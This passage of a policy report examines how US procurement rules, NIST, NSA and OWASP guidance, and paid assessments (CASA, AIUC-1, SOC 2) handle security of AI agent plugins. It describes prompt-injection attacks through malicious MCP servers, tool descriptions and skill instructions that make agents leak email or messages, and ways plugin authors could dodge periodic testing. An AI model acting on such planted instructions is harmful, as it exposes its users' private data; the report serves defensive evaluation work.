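OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), issued on 14 September as memorandum M-22-18, made the guidance a condition of use. Agencies had to obtain a self-attestation from a producer before using its software. The rule covered cloud-based software as well as installed programs, so a company selling access to a hosted MCP server would have had to attest. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, generally does not cover such servers.

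Agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and a year for the rest. NASA wrote to its suppliers in January 2023, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Update to January 2023 Supplier Documentation Requirements for Software Producers*. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had not finished the common form that suppliers were supposed to sign. On 9 June 2023, two days before the first deadline, OMB's memorandum M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023), postponed the deadlines to three and six months after the form's approval.

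CISA released the form on 11 March 2024 (*Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, CISA, 2024). A week later it announced an online repository for completed forms, according to the law firm Wiley's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?* (2024). The deadline for all covered software therefore came in September 2024, more than three years after the order, and the requirement then lasted about 16 months.

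### What a supplier signed

The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) contain the full text. The signer stated that, to the best of their knowledge, the company consistently:

1. developed and built the software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor login, monitoring and encryption of credentials;
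2. made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable;
3. kept provenance records for its own code and third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible";
4. checked for vulnerabilities before each release and ran a programme for receiving and fixing reported flaws.

The statement described how the company worked. It did not guarantee that the product was free of flaws or cover what the product did with a user's data.

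The maker of the finished product had to sign for the code it had developed itself. Developers of the open-source or proprietary components inside the product did not have to sign, because OMB reasoned that the maker of the finished product was best placed to ensure its security. Under the second and third practices, the maker still had to promise to manage vulnerabilities in those components and record where the components came from.

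A supplier that couldn't attest to every practice could list the gaps, explain how it was reducing the risk and submit a plan for closing them. If the agency was satisfied, it could keep using the software while it asked OMB for an extension. A supplier could submit an assessment by an approved outside body instead of signing the attestation, and an agency could require such an assessment for critical products.

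Otherwise, nobody outside the company had to verify the statement. Agencies collected and stored the forms, and could ask for an SBOM or other evidence. A willfully false statement could be a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, and an agency could stop using the product of a supplier that withheld information. The criminal risk would have deterred an executive who knew that the company had no multi-factor login, but it would have mattered less to one who had never asked whether it did, because phrases such as "good-faith effort" are open to interpretation.

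The form also handled updates poorly. An attestation covered future versions of the named product until the company told agencies that its practices no longer conformed. M-22-18 called for attestations at renewals and major version changes, such as from 2.5 to 3.0. The update from 1.0.15 to 1.0.16 that made postmark-mcp malicious would not have triggered a new attestation. Developers also choose their own version numbers, so they could avoid triggering one by labeling a major change as a minor update.

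### The orders of 2025

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden tried to add the missing verification. The White House's *Executive Order 14144* (2025) stated that some suppliers committed to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities". Suppliers would have to send CISA machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence. CISA would check every attestation for completeness and test a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director would publish the sample results, naming the supplier and the software version, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

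Publishing failures would have put a supplier's reputation at risk without the cost of auditing every supplier. But the checks depended on changes to purchasing regulations, and the order gave officials up to 150 days to propose the contract language and begin amending the regulations. After 141 days, on 6 June, President Trump cancelled the plan by signing *Executive Order 14306* (2025), which struck out the provisions on submitting and checking attestations. It did not amend the 2021 order, and suppliers still had to sign the form for another seven months.

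President Trump kept the instruction to update NIST's framework. NIST published a draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), on 17 December. In a presentation on the draft, NIST describes a new practice for "robust and reliable updates", which matters for plugins. NIST planned to finish the update by 31 March 2026, but its *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 as final in mid-April.

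### The 2026 memorandum

*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (OMB M-26-05), issued on 23 January 2026, rescinded both earlier memoranda. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and must develop assurance policies that match their risks and missions. The common form, NIST's framework and contract terms requiring an SBOM are now optional.

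A supplier may therefore still have to sign the old form for one agency, provide an SBOM to another and do neither for a third. M-26-05 makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of whatever runs on its network, but it provides no method for checking plugins.

### An agency buys an agent

Suppose a federal agency bought an agent in 2025 to help its staff with email and appointments. Who would have attested to a calendar plugin depended on how the agency got it:

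| How the plugin arrived | Who attested under the common rule |
|---|---|
| Inside the agent, as shipped | The agent maker, for its own code and its handling of components |
| As a separate purchase, installed or hosted | The plugin's producer |
| As a free trial of a paid plugin | The plugin's producer |
| As free open-source software that staff downloaded | Nobody |
| As free proprietary software available to the public | Nobody, but the agency had to assess the risk |

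Many plugins that staff add after purchase belong in the last two rows. The agent maker's attestation would not have covered them, because the maker had not built them into its product. An employee could have installed a skill like those in the ClawHavoc campaign even though the agency held a valid form for the agent. Neither the agent maker nor the skill's author would have broken the attestation rule.

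OMB exempted free proprietary software, such as web browsers, because its users have no opportunity to negotiate with the producer. The same is true of a free skill on GitHub. Its author sells nothing to the government and may not know that an official has installed it, so the threat of losing a contract has no effect.

If the agency buys the same agent today, M-26-05 has no specific rule for any row of the table. The agency's own policy and contract determine who must attest, if anyone. Two parts of the memorandum could still help with plugins. The first is the "complete" inventory, which should include a plugin that an employee added last week, although agencies may not read it that way. M-22-18 asked agencies to list the software subject to its requirements, which left out most free plugins.

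If an agency requires a software bill of materials (SBOM) for a cloud platform, OMB says the contract should specify the "runtime production environment", meaning the software that is running. For a hosted agent, this list could show plugins added after the sale. It would reveal less about an MCP server on another company's machines, so the agency would also need a list of the agent's outside connections.

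An agency has the most influence over the agent maker, because it wants the contract. The agency could require an agent that runs only plugin versions the agency has approved. This would also protect the agency from free plugins, whose authors it can't influence. The common form would have allowed this requirement, because agencies could attach their own requirements as an addendum.

### Whether the common form was worth keeping

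OMB justified the withdrawal by saying that M-22-18 had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", diverted agencies from tailoring their requirements and neglected insecure hardware. The first criticism repeats wording that the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025) had used against Biden's January 2025 order. The fact sheet also argued that individual departments are better placed to weigh technical decisions against their budgets.

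CISA estimated that completing the form would take three hours and 20 minutes, including finding the necessary information. That estimate doesn't include the work of changing how a company develops software, or the work for agencies that had to collect forms and request extensions. The rules also caused some uncertainty for contractors, according to Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). A small plugin company without a lawyer might well have hesitated to sign a statement that carried a criminal penalty.

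Tailoring requirements makes sense for plugins because their access varies, but the old rules already allowed it. Agencies could demand outside assessments, SBOMs and evidence from automated tests when a product was important enough. The common form set a minimum. OMB's stronger argument is that collecting the form took time agencies could have spent on better checks. OMB's point about hardware is fair, but it could have added hardware rules without dropping the form.

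The main objection to the withdrawal is that the government no longer has a common minimum. A small agency with few security staff may ask for very little, and its suppliers would not have to complete a federal form. *Trump's New Cyber Executive Order Preserves Many Cyber Initiatives*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, had already described the June 2025 order as slashing efforts to improve software security through procurement. *Cybersecurity takes a big hit in new Trump executive order* (Goodin, 2025) reported that security practitioners were worried about that order. Their concerns predate M-26-05 but apply more strongly now that the form is optional too.

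Separate rules could also create more paperwork. M-22-18 encouraged suppliers to write one attestation that every agency could use. If 20 agencies each wrote a different form that took as long to complete as that one, a supplier to all of them would spend about 67 hours instead of three and a third. The total would fall if most agencies asked for nothing and barely change if they all kept CISA's form. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) concludes that the practical effect "remains to be seen".

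There is little evidence on whether the attestations improved security. In M-23-16, OMB promised to start collecting figures within a year on how many products fell short of the minimum, but M-26-05 cites none. The most direct official assessment is the statement in the January 2025 order that some suppliers left known flaws unfixed, which gives no numbers or names. It supports the criticism that a signature alone achieves little. The sample checks would have shown how many attestations were true, but the White House cancelled them before they began. "Unproven" is therefore accurate, but the lack of evidence is a better reason to test the form than to drop it.

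OMB could restore minimum requirements for agents, without bringing back the whole system, through a short common contract clause. The clause could require every agent sold to the government to keep a list of its plugins, block unapproved ones and verify each installed version. Each agency would still decide which plugins to approve. CISA could test these functions on a sample of agents, which would produce better evidence than another signed statement from the supplier.

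## Standards for agent components from NIST, NSA and OWASP

A contract clause or certificate for plugins needs criteria that a tester can apply. In the United States, three organisations are writing guidance that could supply these criteria: NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose volunteers publish lists of security risks. NIST's work on agents is still in draft or only planned. The NSA and OWASP have published specific recommendations but cannot require plugin authors to follow them.

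### New names at NIST

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. In these documents, "SI" therefore means the same as "AI" and includes systems that are no cleverer than people, such as an ordinary email assistant. NIST has not changed its older publications, so readers will see both terms.

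NIST's AI centre had already changed its name once, when the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI (NIST, 2025). The NSA has also renamed its own centre (NSA, 2026).

| Earlier name | Current name |
|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
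| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) |
| NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks | NIST SP 2400-102 |
| NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center |

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include writing security guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards and evaluating systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The list does not include certifying products. According to NIST's news page, the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. The centre could test agents under it before agencies buy them, though NIST's summary does not mention plugins.

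### NIST's work on agents

NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026. It is a programme of work, not a standard. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work:

1. helping industry develop standards for agents, and leading in international standards bodies;
2. supporting open-source protocols for agents;
3. researching the security and identity of agents.

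The second could help plugins most, because MCP is an open-source protocol that leaves many security measures optional.

In January the centre asked the public how to secure agents, with answers due by 9 March, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says the questions covered weaknesses that arise when agents use tools, human supervision, change management, and logging. All of these topics are relevant to plugins, but a request for information sets no requirements. Pillsbury nonetheless advises companies to take part, because NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence purchasing rules and financial supervisors.

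The planned control overlays would be closer to usable criteria. They build on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, a final catalogue of safeguards, or controls, that organisations select and adapt. An overlay selects the controls in advance for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified" sets of controls with supplementary guidance. For example, an overlay could turn a general control on software that users install into a rule that an agent loads only skills whose fingerprints are on the employer's approved list.

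NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. The multi-agent overlay would have to deal with a plugin whose output passes from one agent to the next as if it were an instruction. But as of 20 October 2026, the only outline on NIST's project page was for predictive AI, and both agent overlays were still just proposed use cases.

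NIST has a separate project on agent identity. In a concept paper open for comment until 2 April 2026, it asked how existing login and permission standards could apply to agents. Pillsbury says a demonstration project may follow. The work was still limited to general principles in late October, when NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the second post in a blog series.

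An agent with its own identity could receive access to a calendar without inheriting access to everything else its user can open. The mail server's log would also show that the agent, not the user, had sent a message. But a skill works through the agent, so its actions would appear under the agent's identity. An investigator trying to find out which of twelve installed skills had caused a leak would need the agent's own record of which instructions it had loaded.

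NIST's newest document on agents is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of attacks and defences. The first public draft appeared on 9 November, and comments are due by 18 December. This edition focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index of them, according to NIST's announcement (2026). NIST intends the taxonomy to inform later standards. A certificate could use the index to state exactly which attacks a laboratory had tried, so that buyers could compare products. The certificate would still need its own criteria for passing.

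### The NSA's advice on MCP servers

The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) is a finished document, labelled version 1.0, which the NSA (2026) released on 20 May. It is advice for organisations that use MCP, particularly operators of national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors. The NSA makes nine recommendations:

1. Choose servers that someone still maintains, apply the strictest available code review and run them locally where possible.
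2. Keep tools that handle public data apart from those that handle sensitive data, and filter outgoing connections.
3. Check every input against a schema, an expected range and its intended context.
4. Run each tool in a sandbox with only the access it needs.
5. Sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or replay them.
6. Treat the output of every tool as untrusted, even if the tool has passed a review.
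7. Log every tool call, with its exact parameters and the identities involved.
8. Keep an inventory of servers and tools, and patch known flaws.
9. Scan the network for unprotected or unauthorised servers.

The NSA advises organisations always to prefer a local server for private data. Following this advice would avoid many of the problems with remote servers, because an organisation can pin and inspect a program that runs on its own machines. In the EU, it would also favour the kind of plugin that the Cyber Resilience Act covers. But many companies offer only a hosted server and don't release the program for customers to run themselves.

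The NSA also suggests using "the MCP Registry service" to list approved servers for internal use. It presumably means a private catalogue, but a hurried administrator could mistake this for an endorsement of the public MCP Registry, whose maintainers do almost no moderation.

The NSA points out that a server users have already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone approving it again. Yet none of the NSA's nine recommendations specifies which changes should require a new approval.

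In one of the NSA's examples, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description when the user installed it. After the second use, it replaced that description with one that manipulated the agent into exposing WhatsApp messages. A laboratory that tested the malicious server by itself would have found no messages to steal, and one that called it only once would have seen only the harmless description.

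The recommendations would also have had limited success against postmark-mcp. A filter on outgoing connections could not have stopped it, and the agent's log would have shown only the recipients the agent had asked for. To notice the extra recipient, the employer would have had to compare the agent's request with what the server sent to the mail service, which the NSA's advice on logging doesn't include. A strict code review could have found the line that added the recipient, if the employer had repeated the review for that update.

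### OWASP's two lists

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 (Palo Alto Networks, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, 2025). The list's entry ASI04 covers the supply chain, including the third-party tools an agent uses. The list may influence official standards, since NIST's website hosts *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders. ASI04 is a useful shared name for a type of risk, but it is too broad for a laboratory to test.

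OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) is narrower. It covers ten risks, from malicious skills to a lack of oversight by employers, and gives countermeasures for each. OWASP classes the project as an "incubator", its label for early-stage work. The document from June is version 0.5, but the project's web page lists version 1.0, dated March, so a contract that required compliance with the list would have to name the exact version.

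Some of the countermeasures are precise. For example, OWASP tells agent makers to use a safe reader for a skill's header and to reject unexpected fields. The header is written in YAML, a format for structured text, and some programs that read YAML will run a command hidden in it. If an agent used such a program, an attacker's command could run as soon as the agent loaded the skill, before the user asked for anything.

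OWASP is also stricter than the NSA about updates. It recommends that companies pin each skill to a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint of its contents), refuse unsigned updates and have a person approve every new version. These steps would have given an employer a chance to stop the altered Paperclip clones, if the hash had covered the added setup document and the person approving the update had read it.

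Other recommendations are less effective than they appear. OWASP's first countermeasure against malicious skills is to require signatures, but the ClawHavoc attackers could have signed their own uploads. Its sample sandbox code runs a skill's script for up to 30 seconds without a network connection. No model takes part, so the test wouldn't cover the skill's written instructions. OWASP also repeats Snyk's finding that every malicious skill combined harmful code with harmful instructions. VirusTotal later found that most malicious skills in its analysis contained no malicious code, which suggests that a laboratory shouldn't rely on finding both.

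### A bill of materials for an agent

The NSA and OWASP want organisations to know which plugins they are running. A software bill of materials (SBOM) for an agent would have to list its model, skills, tools and standing prompts as well as its software packages, since each can change what the agent does. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already describe AI models and datasets.

The parts of an agent need different identifiers. A skill is a set of files, so a hash can identify its exact contents. A hash can also identify a prompt, and a company can publish the hash without revealing the text. A local MCP server has a package version and a hash. For a remote server, the list can give only the address and a hash of the tool descriptions. If the agent reaches a model over the internet, the customer has no file to check, so the list has to rely on the version name given by the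 model's maker.

The agent would have to produce the list and keep it current, because a list the agent maker supplied at sale would be out of date once an employee added a plugin.

OWASP proposes a standard header for individual skills, called the Universal Skill Format. It records the author, permissions, required programs, risk level, latest scan, signature and hash. The following entry for the calendar plugin adapts that proposal and adds the model and the remote server. All the values are invented.

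| Field | Entry | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | team-calendar 1.4.2 | Whether the author labels changes honestly |
| Author | Example Software, with its signing key | Whether the author means well |
| Skill files | SKILL.md and one script, with a hash | What the instructions lead an agent to do |
| Remote server | calendar.example.com, with a hash of its tool descriptions | Which program is running there today |
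| Tools | list_events, create_event | What else the server does when the agent calls them |
| Tested with | Model A, version 3 | How another model would behave |
| Permissions | Read and write the calendar; contact calendar.example.com | Whether the agent enforces these limits |
| Risk level | L1 (low) | Whether anyone but the author agrees |
| Last scan | 1 December 2026, passed | What the scanner missed |

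If the author added the instruction from the earlier example, which tells the agent to paste private correspondence into invitations, only the lines for the version number and the hash would have to change. Those lines would also change if the author corrected a spelling mistake.

OWASP cites a study of 98,380 skills in which 157 were confirmed as malicious, and 73.2% of those had features hidden from the user. A list compiled from skill authors' own declarations would leave such features out. OWASP warns that an author can declare a destructive skill harmless, yet it also says the declared risk level would let companies apply automatic rules "without per-skill review". That would be safe only if someone other than the author had set the level.

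The proposed format also needs tighter definitions. OWASP's sample header denies the skill access to the shell, the program that runs typed commands, but lists two command-line programs as requirements. An agent can start such programs without a shell, so two agent makers could interpret the restriction differently. The header also contains a hash of "the complete skill package". If the package includes the header, adding the hash changes the contents it is supposed to identify, so a standard would have to specify which parts to exclude from the hash.

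Even an imperfect list would help after an attack. An employer with an up-to-date one could have searched it for the names and hashes of the Paperclip clones and deleted the installed copies the day Vercel removed the listings.

### Criteria a laboratory could test

Several recommendations from the NSA and OWASP describe behaviour that a laboratory could observe. Neither organisation provides a complete test procedure, but the tests could look like this:

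| Requirement | Source | Product tested | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confine each tool | NSA, OWASP | Agent | A script tries to read a dummy password file outside its folder and must fail |
| Read skill headers safely | OWASP | Agent | A harmless command hidden in a header must not run |
| Detect altered skills | OWASP | Agent | The tester changes one file after approval, and the agent must refuse the skill or raise an alert |
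| Check inputs | NSA | MCP server | The server must reject missing fields and oversized text |
| Refuse replayed messages | NSA | MCP server | The tester resends a recorded request, which must have no effect |
| Log every call | NSA | Agent | After 100 calls, the log must contain all 100 with the correct parameters |
| Declare network access accurately | OWASP | Plugin | The tester records every address the plugin contacts and compares it with the declaration |

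Four of the seven tests apply to the agent, so a laboratory could run them once for each version, and the results would benefit users of every plugin. The third test would have exposed Plugin4Shell if it had been extended to cover a swap during installation. The last test must be repeated for each plugin and each update, and it can miss a plugin that is harmless until a certain date or until it finds a particular file. OWASP lists such delayed attacks among the weaknesses of scanning.

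Other recommendations concern how an organisation works. A laboratory can't tell from a copy of an agent whether an employer keeps an inventory, patches promptly or scans its network every month, but an auditor could check the employer's records. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework describes how a supplier should work, so it also suits an audit better than a product test.

Some recommendations only state an aim. The NSA says organisations should treat the automatic discovery of new tools "with caution", and OWASP wants scanners to evaluate a skill's intent. Two competent testers could disagree about whether a product meets either recommendation. The NSA's advice to choose supported projects is also open to interpretation, but a rule could make it testable by requiring, for instance, a named maintainer and a response to security reports within 14 days.

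Detecting hidden instructions is harder to turn into a test. Both organisations recommend it, but the same attack may fail many times against a model and then succeed, so one clean run proves little. Suppose a hidden instruction makes an agent leak an email in 1% of attempts. A laboratory that tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing no leak. It would need 299 attempts without a leak to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and another 299 for each additional model.

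A 1% failure rate may also be far too high for an agent that reads thousands of emails a day. The result applies only to the attacks the laboratory tried, so a certificate should name the types of attack it covers, perhaps using NIST's index once it is final. The laboratory should keep some of its test cases secret and replace them regularly. If it published all of them, developers could block those exact phrases and pass without making the agent much safer.

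## Paid assessment by independent bodies: Google's CASA and AIUC-1

Some developers already pay outsiders to test their software against detailed criteria. Google requires the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA) for apps that request access to the most sensitive data in users' accounts. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, certifies AI agents against its own voluntary standard, AIUC-1, and links the certificate to insurance.

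### Which apps need CASA

An app that wants data from a Google account has to ask for scopes, each of which is permission for something specific, such as reading email. Google divides scopes into three groups. Nango, which helps developers connect their apps to other services, gives examples of each:

| Scope | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive | The user's email address | Optional |
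| Sensitive | Sending from Gmail, most calendar functions | Google verifies the app |
| Restricted | Reading Gmail, most access to Google Drive | Google verifies the app, and it needs a CASA assessment |

Because the requirement depends on access, a hosted MCP server that reads Gmail needs an assessment, even though the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover it. It is less clear whether local servers need one. Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires an assessment if an app stores or transmits restricted data on servers, but Google's *Security Assessment* requires one for any app that requests restricted scopes.

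A developer can avoid an operator's own review by moving to a less demanding marketplace, but can't avoid CASA that way because Google controls the data. Enforcement has had gaps, however. In January 2020, under an earlier version of the audit, a small developer reported in GMass' *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit* that the app Wordzen had skipped the assessment and still had full access to Gmail.

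Several risky plugins would not need an assessment. The calendar plugin from the earlier examples normally needs only sensitive scopes to manage appointments and send invitations. postmark-mcp sent email through Postmark, which Google does not control. A text-only skill needs no new permission from Google, because it works through a connection the agent already has. If a laboratory has approved that connection, the approval does not cover a skill containing instructions to misuse it.

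### What the laboratories test

The App Defense Alliance, formerly led by Google and now part of the Linux Foundation, maintains CASA. The scheme has three tiers, and an app's tier depends on its number of users, the scopes it requests and other features. The tier can rise from one year to the next, and an app that reaches tier 3 stays there. Nango reports, on what it calls anecdotal evidence, that requesting ten or more restricted scopes may be enough to put an app in tier 3.

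Developers of tier 2 apps could once scan their own software, but an authorised laboratory now has to do this. D'Mello (2024) quotes Google's notice ending self-scanning in *Casa verification*, a post on a developer forum. The testing company DEKRA says in its *Cloud Application Security Assessment* that it is one of 11 authorised laboratories, and the Alliance's list also includes KPMG and NCC Group.

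The requirements come from OWASP's checklist for web applications. The App Defense Alliance's *Update 03-29-2023* (2023) cut them from 134 to 73 and required apps to pass every one. An app that passes receives a "letter of validation". Developers who hold certain other security certificates can skip some checks.

The App Defense Alliance's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)* describes the assessment as a time-limited audit of the interfaces that outsiders can reach. The audit excludes cloud infrastructure and communication between the developer's own servers. A laboratory could therefore find that a hosted MCP server lets one customer open another's mailbox. It would be much less likely to notice that the server sends a copy of each email to its author, because the copying happens behind the interface.

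The 2023 requirements also predate MCP and the skill format, so they don't mention either. They don't test what a tool description or a skill's instructions might lead a model to do. The Alliance is developing evaluations for AI tools and agents, according to *App Defense Alliance*, an overview of its programmes.

### Cost and yearly renewal

Developers have complained about the process and the cost. GMass wrote its updates partly for developers who were "frustrated with the process". D'Mello asked whether everyone would now have to pay and what an assessment for restricted access to Google Drive would cost. The price depends on the tier, and Nango warns that tier 3 takes far more work and money than tier 2.

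Even a modest fee matters to a small seller. If an annual assessment cost €1,000 (an invented figure), the developer of a €20 email plugin would have to sell 50 copies a year to pay for it.

The cost does give developers a reason to request less access. A plugin that only sends email can ask for the sensitive scope and avoid CASA. Google then won't let the plugin read users' mail, even if it later turns malicious.

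Developers must renew the assessment every 12 months from the date of the last letter, according to Google's *Annual Recertification*. The Alliance recommends security tests throughout development but requires only the yearly update.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Former Anthropic staff were among its founders, and it developed AIUC-1 with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE, according to KPMG.

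The July 2026 version of the standard has 51 requirements, some optional, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The text accompanies AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

Certification has three steps:

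1. An auditor that AIUC has accredited checks the evidence that the agent's maker follows the required practices.
2. AIUC tests the agent itself, for example by trying to make it take unauthorised actions.
3. AIUC reviews the results and decides whether to issue the certificate.

AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every three months, and the maker goes through a full audit each year. Schellman was the first auditing firm that AIUC authorised. Others have followed, including Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation.

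### What AIUC-1 requires for plugins

AIUC-1 mentions MCP servers by name in examples under three requirements, and skills in one optional example. The main provisions for plugins are:

| Subject | Expected | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Limit the agent to authorised services, such as approved MCP servers | Run code and the company's own MCP servers in a sandbox |
| Connections | Authenticate and encrypt them | Check what passes between the agent and its tools |
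| Tool calls | Validate, limit and log them | Have a person approve sensitive actions |
| Changes after approval | No specific rule for plugins | Watch for altered MCP tool definitions |
| Skills | No specific rule | Scan them for hidden instructions |

The measures most specific to plugins are optional, and some have odd limits. The sandbox example mentions a company's own MCP servers but not those written by outsiders, which need confinement more. The requirement to investigate suppliers covers only those that provide AI models, so an agent maker could meet it without investigating any plugin authors.

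AIUC's rules on change have a similar gap. Agent makers must decide which changes need formal approval, including a new model, a major change to the standing prompt, or any change that moves test scores by about 10%. The list does not mention adding or updating a tool. A tool update containing a line of code that secretly copies emails would probably not affect the agent's test scores.

AIUC gives financial regulators stricter advice, recommending that banks treat changes to tools, connected systems and suppliers as possible reasons to reassess an agent. AIUC could close much of the gap by adding the same list to its own standard.

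The quarterly tests are still useful for plugins because they examine the agent together with the tools it has at the time. Unlike a test of an MCP server by itself, they can show whether one tool's output makes the agent misuse another tool. They do not cover plugins that customers add after the test.

### Certified products and insurance

The certified products named in recent announcements are agents or AI applications, not individual plugins. Fieldguide (2026) announced certification for its audit agents in May 2026. KPMG holds a certificate for its aIQ Capture platform, and the coding companies Lovable and Cursor have also received certification, according to CFO Dive.

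KPMG said that more than 900 technical tests of its platform found no critical or major vulnerabilities. But the tests covered many kinds of failure, so the testers may have tried each attack too few times to rule out an occasional success.

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that AIUC also offers liability cover for AI vendors and their customers. Existing insurance policies generally do not address AI risks explicitly, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with AIUC. This leaves companies unsure whether their insurer would pay if an agent caused a loss.

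A certificate can make insurance easier to obtain. The voice AI company ElevenLabs says its certification allowed "leading insurers" to underwrite AI-specific cover for the first time, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. But the certificate is not itself insurance, and a customer still needs to read the policy to find out whether it covers losses caused by an outsider's plugin, and whether that includes plugins the customer installed.

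### How SOC 2 differs

Many business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs SOC 2. An accountant examining the company behind the calendar plugin might check whether former employees lose access to its servers and whether someone approves changes to its code.

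Those controls reduce the risk that an intruder will tamper with the plugin, but they do not show what the plugin's instructions make an agent do. The company could publish ten plugins under the same controls without the accountant testing any of them, even if one pasted private email into invitations.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines the two kinds of assessment, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). "Comprehensive" is too strong a word where plugins are concerned, because a review of an agent maker and its agent can still leave out a plugin by another company, particularly one that a customer adds later.

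| | CASA | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | An app's exposed interfaces | An agent and its maker's safeguards | An organisation's controls |
| Who checks | An authorised laboratory | An accredited auditor and AIUC | An accounting firm |
| Who pays | The app's developer | The agent's maker | The organisation |
| When the assessor returns | Yearly | Tests every three months, audit yearly | Usually yearly |
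| Does it cover a third-party plugin? | If the plugin itself requests restricted data | Only as part of the tested agent | Not individually |

None of the three establishes who compensates a user after a failure. AIUC-1 comes closest through its link to insurance, but that helps only customers whose vendor has bought suitable cover.

### One tested version out of 52

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a hosted email plugin every week and has the plugin assessed once a year. The laboratory tests one of the 52 versions that users receive each year, or about 2%. A harmful change added the week after the test would go untested for 51 weeks. If the change is equally likely to arrive in any week, the average wait until the next test is about 25 weeks.

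Testing every three months, as AIUC does for agents, would cover four versions. The longest wait would fall to 12 weeks and the average to six. Both calculations assume that the test detects the change and that the author leaves it in place. A dishonest author who knows when the next test is due could remove the change before it and restore the change afterwards.

Random sampling makes that harder. Suppose the laboratory picks four of the 52 versions without telling the author which. If the harmful change stays in 13 consecutive versions, the laboratory has about a 70% chance of testing at least one of them. If the change appears in only one version, the chance is about 8%. Sampling therefore works well against lasting abuse but poorly against a brief attack such as postmark-mcp, which was public for about eight days before Koi exposed it.

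Automatic tests can cover every release. Before each update, software could have the plugin send ten emails from a test account and compare the actual recipients with the requested ones. This would have caught postmark-mcp's hidden copies, unless the plugin could detect the test account. Such tests would not catch misuse that nobody had thought to test for.

Permission limits help the laboratory decide which releases also need human review. Suppose the agent blocks the plugin from using any permission or contacting any address that the laboratory has not assessed. If five of the year's 52 versions require a new permission or address, the laboratory reviews those five before users get them, along with four chosen at random from the other 47. At two hours each (an invented figure), these nine reviews take 18 hours a year, compared with 104 hours for reviewing all 52 versions. Every version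 still goes through the automatic tests.

AIUC recommends a similar approach, which it calls targeted reassessment, for banks. The reviewer rechecks only what a change affects, if the developer can show what stayed the same. For a remote server, the laboratory would also need to test the live service without notice.

A certificate should show what kind of check each version received. A user in November learns very little from a certificate dated January. A public record could instead show that the current version passed its automatic tests yesterday and that a person last reviewed the plugin in September. This would also keep approval tied to an exact version without requiring a full assessment every week.

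### Whether paid assessors are lenient

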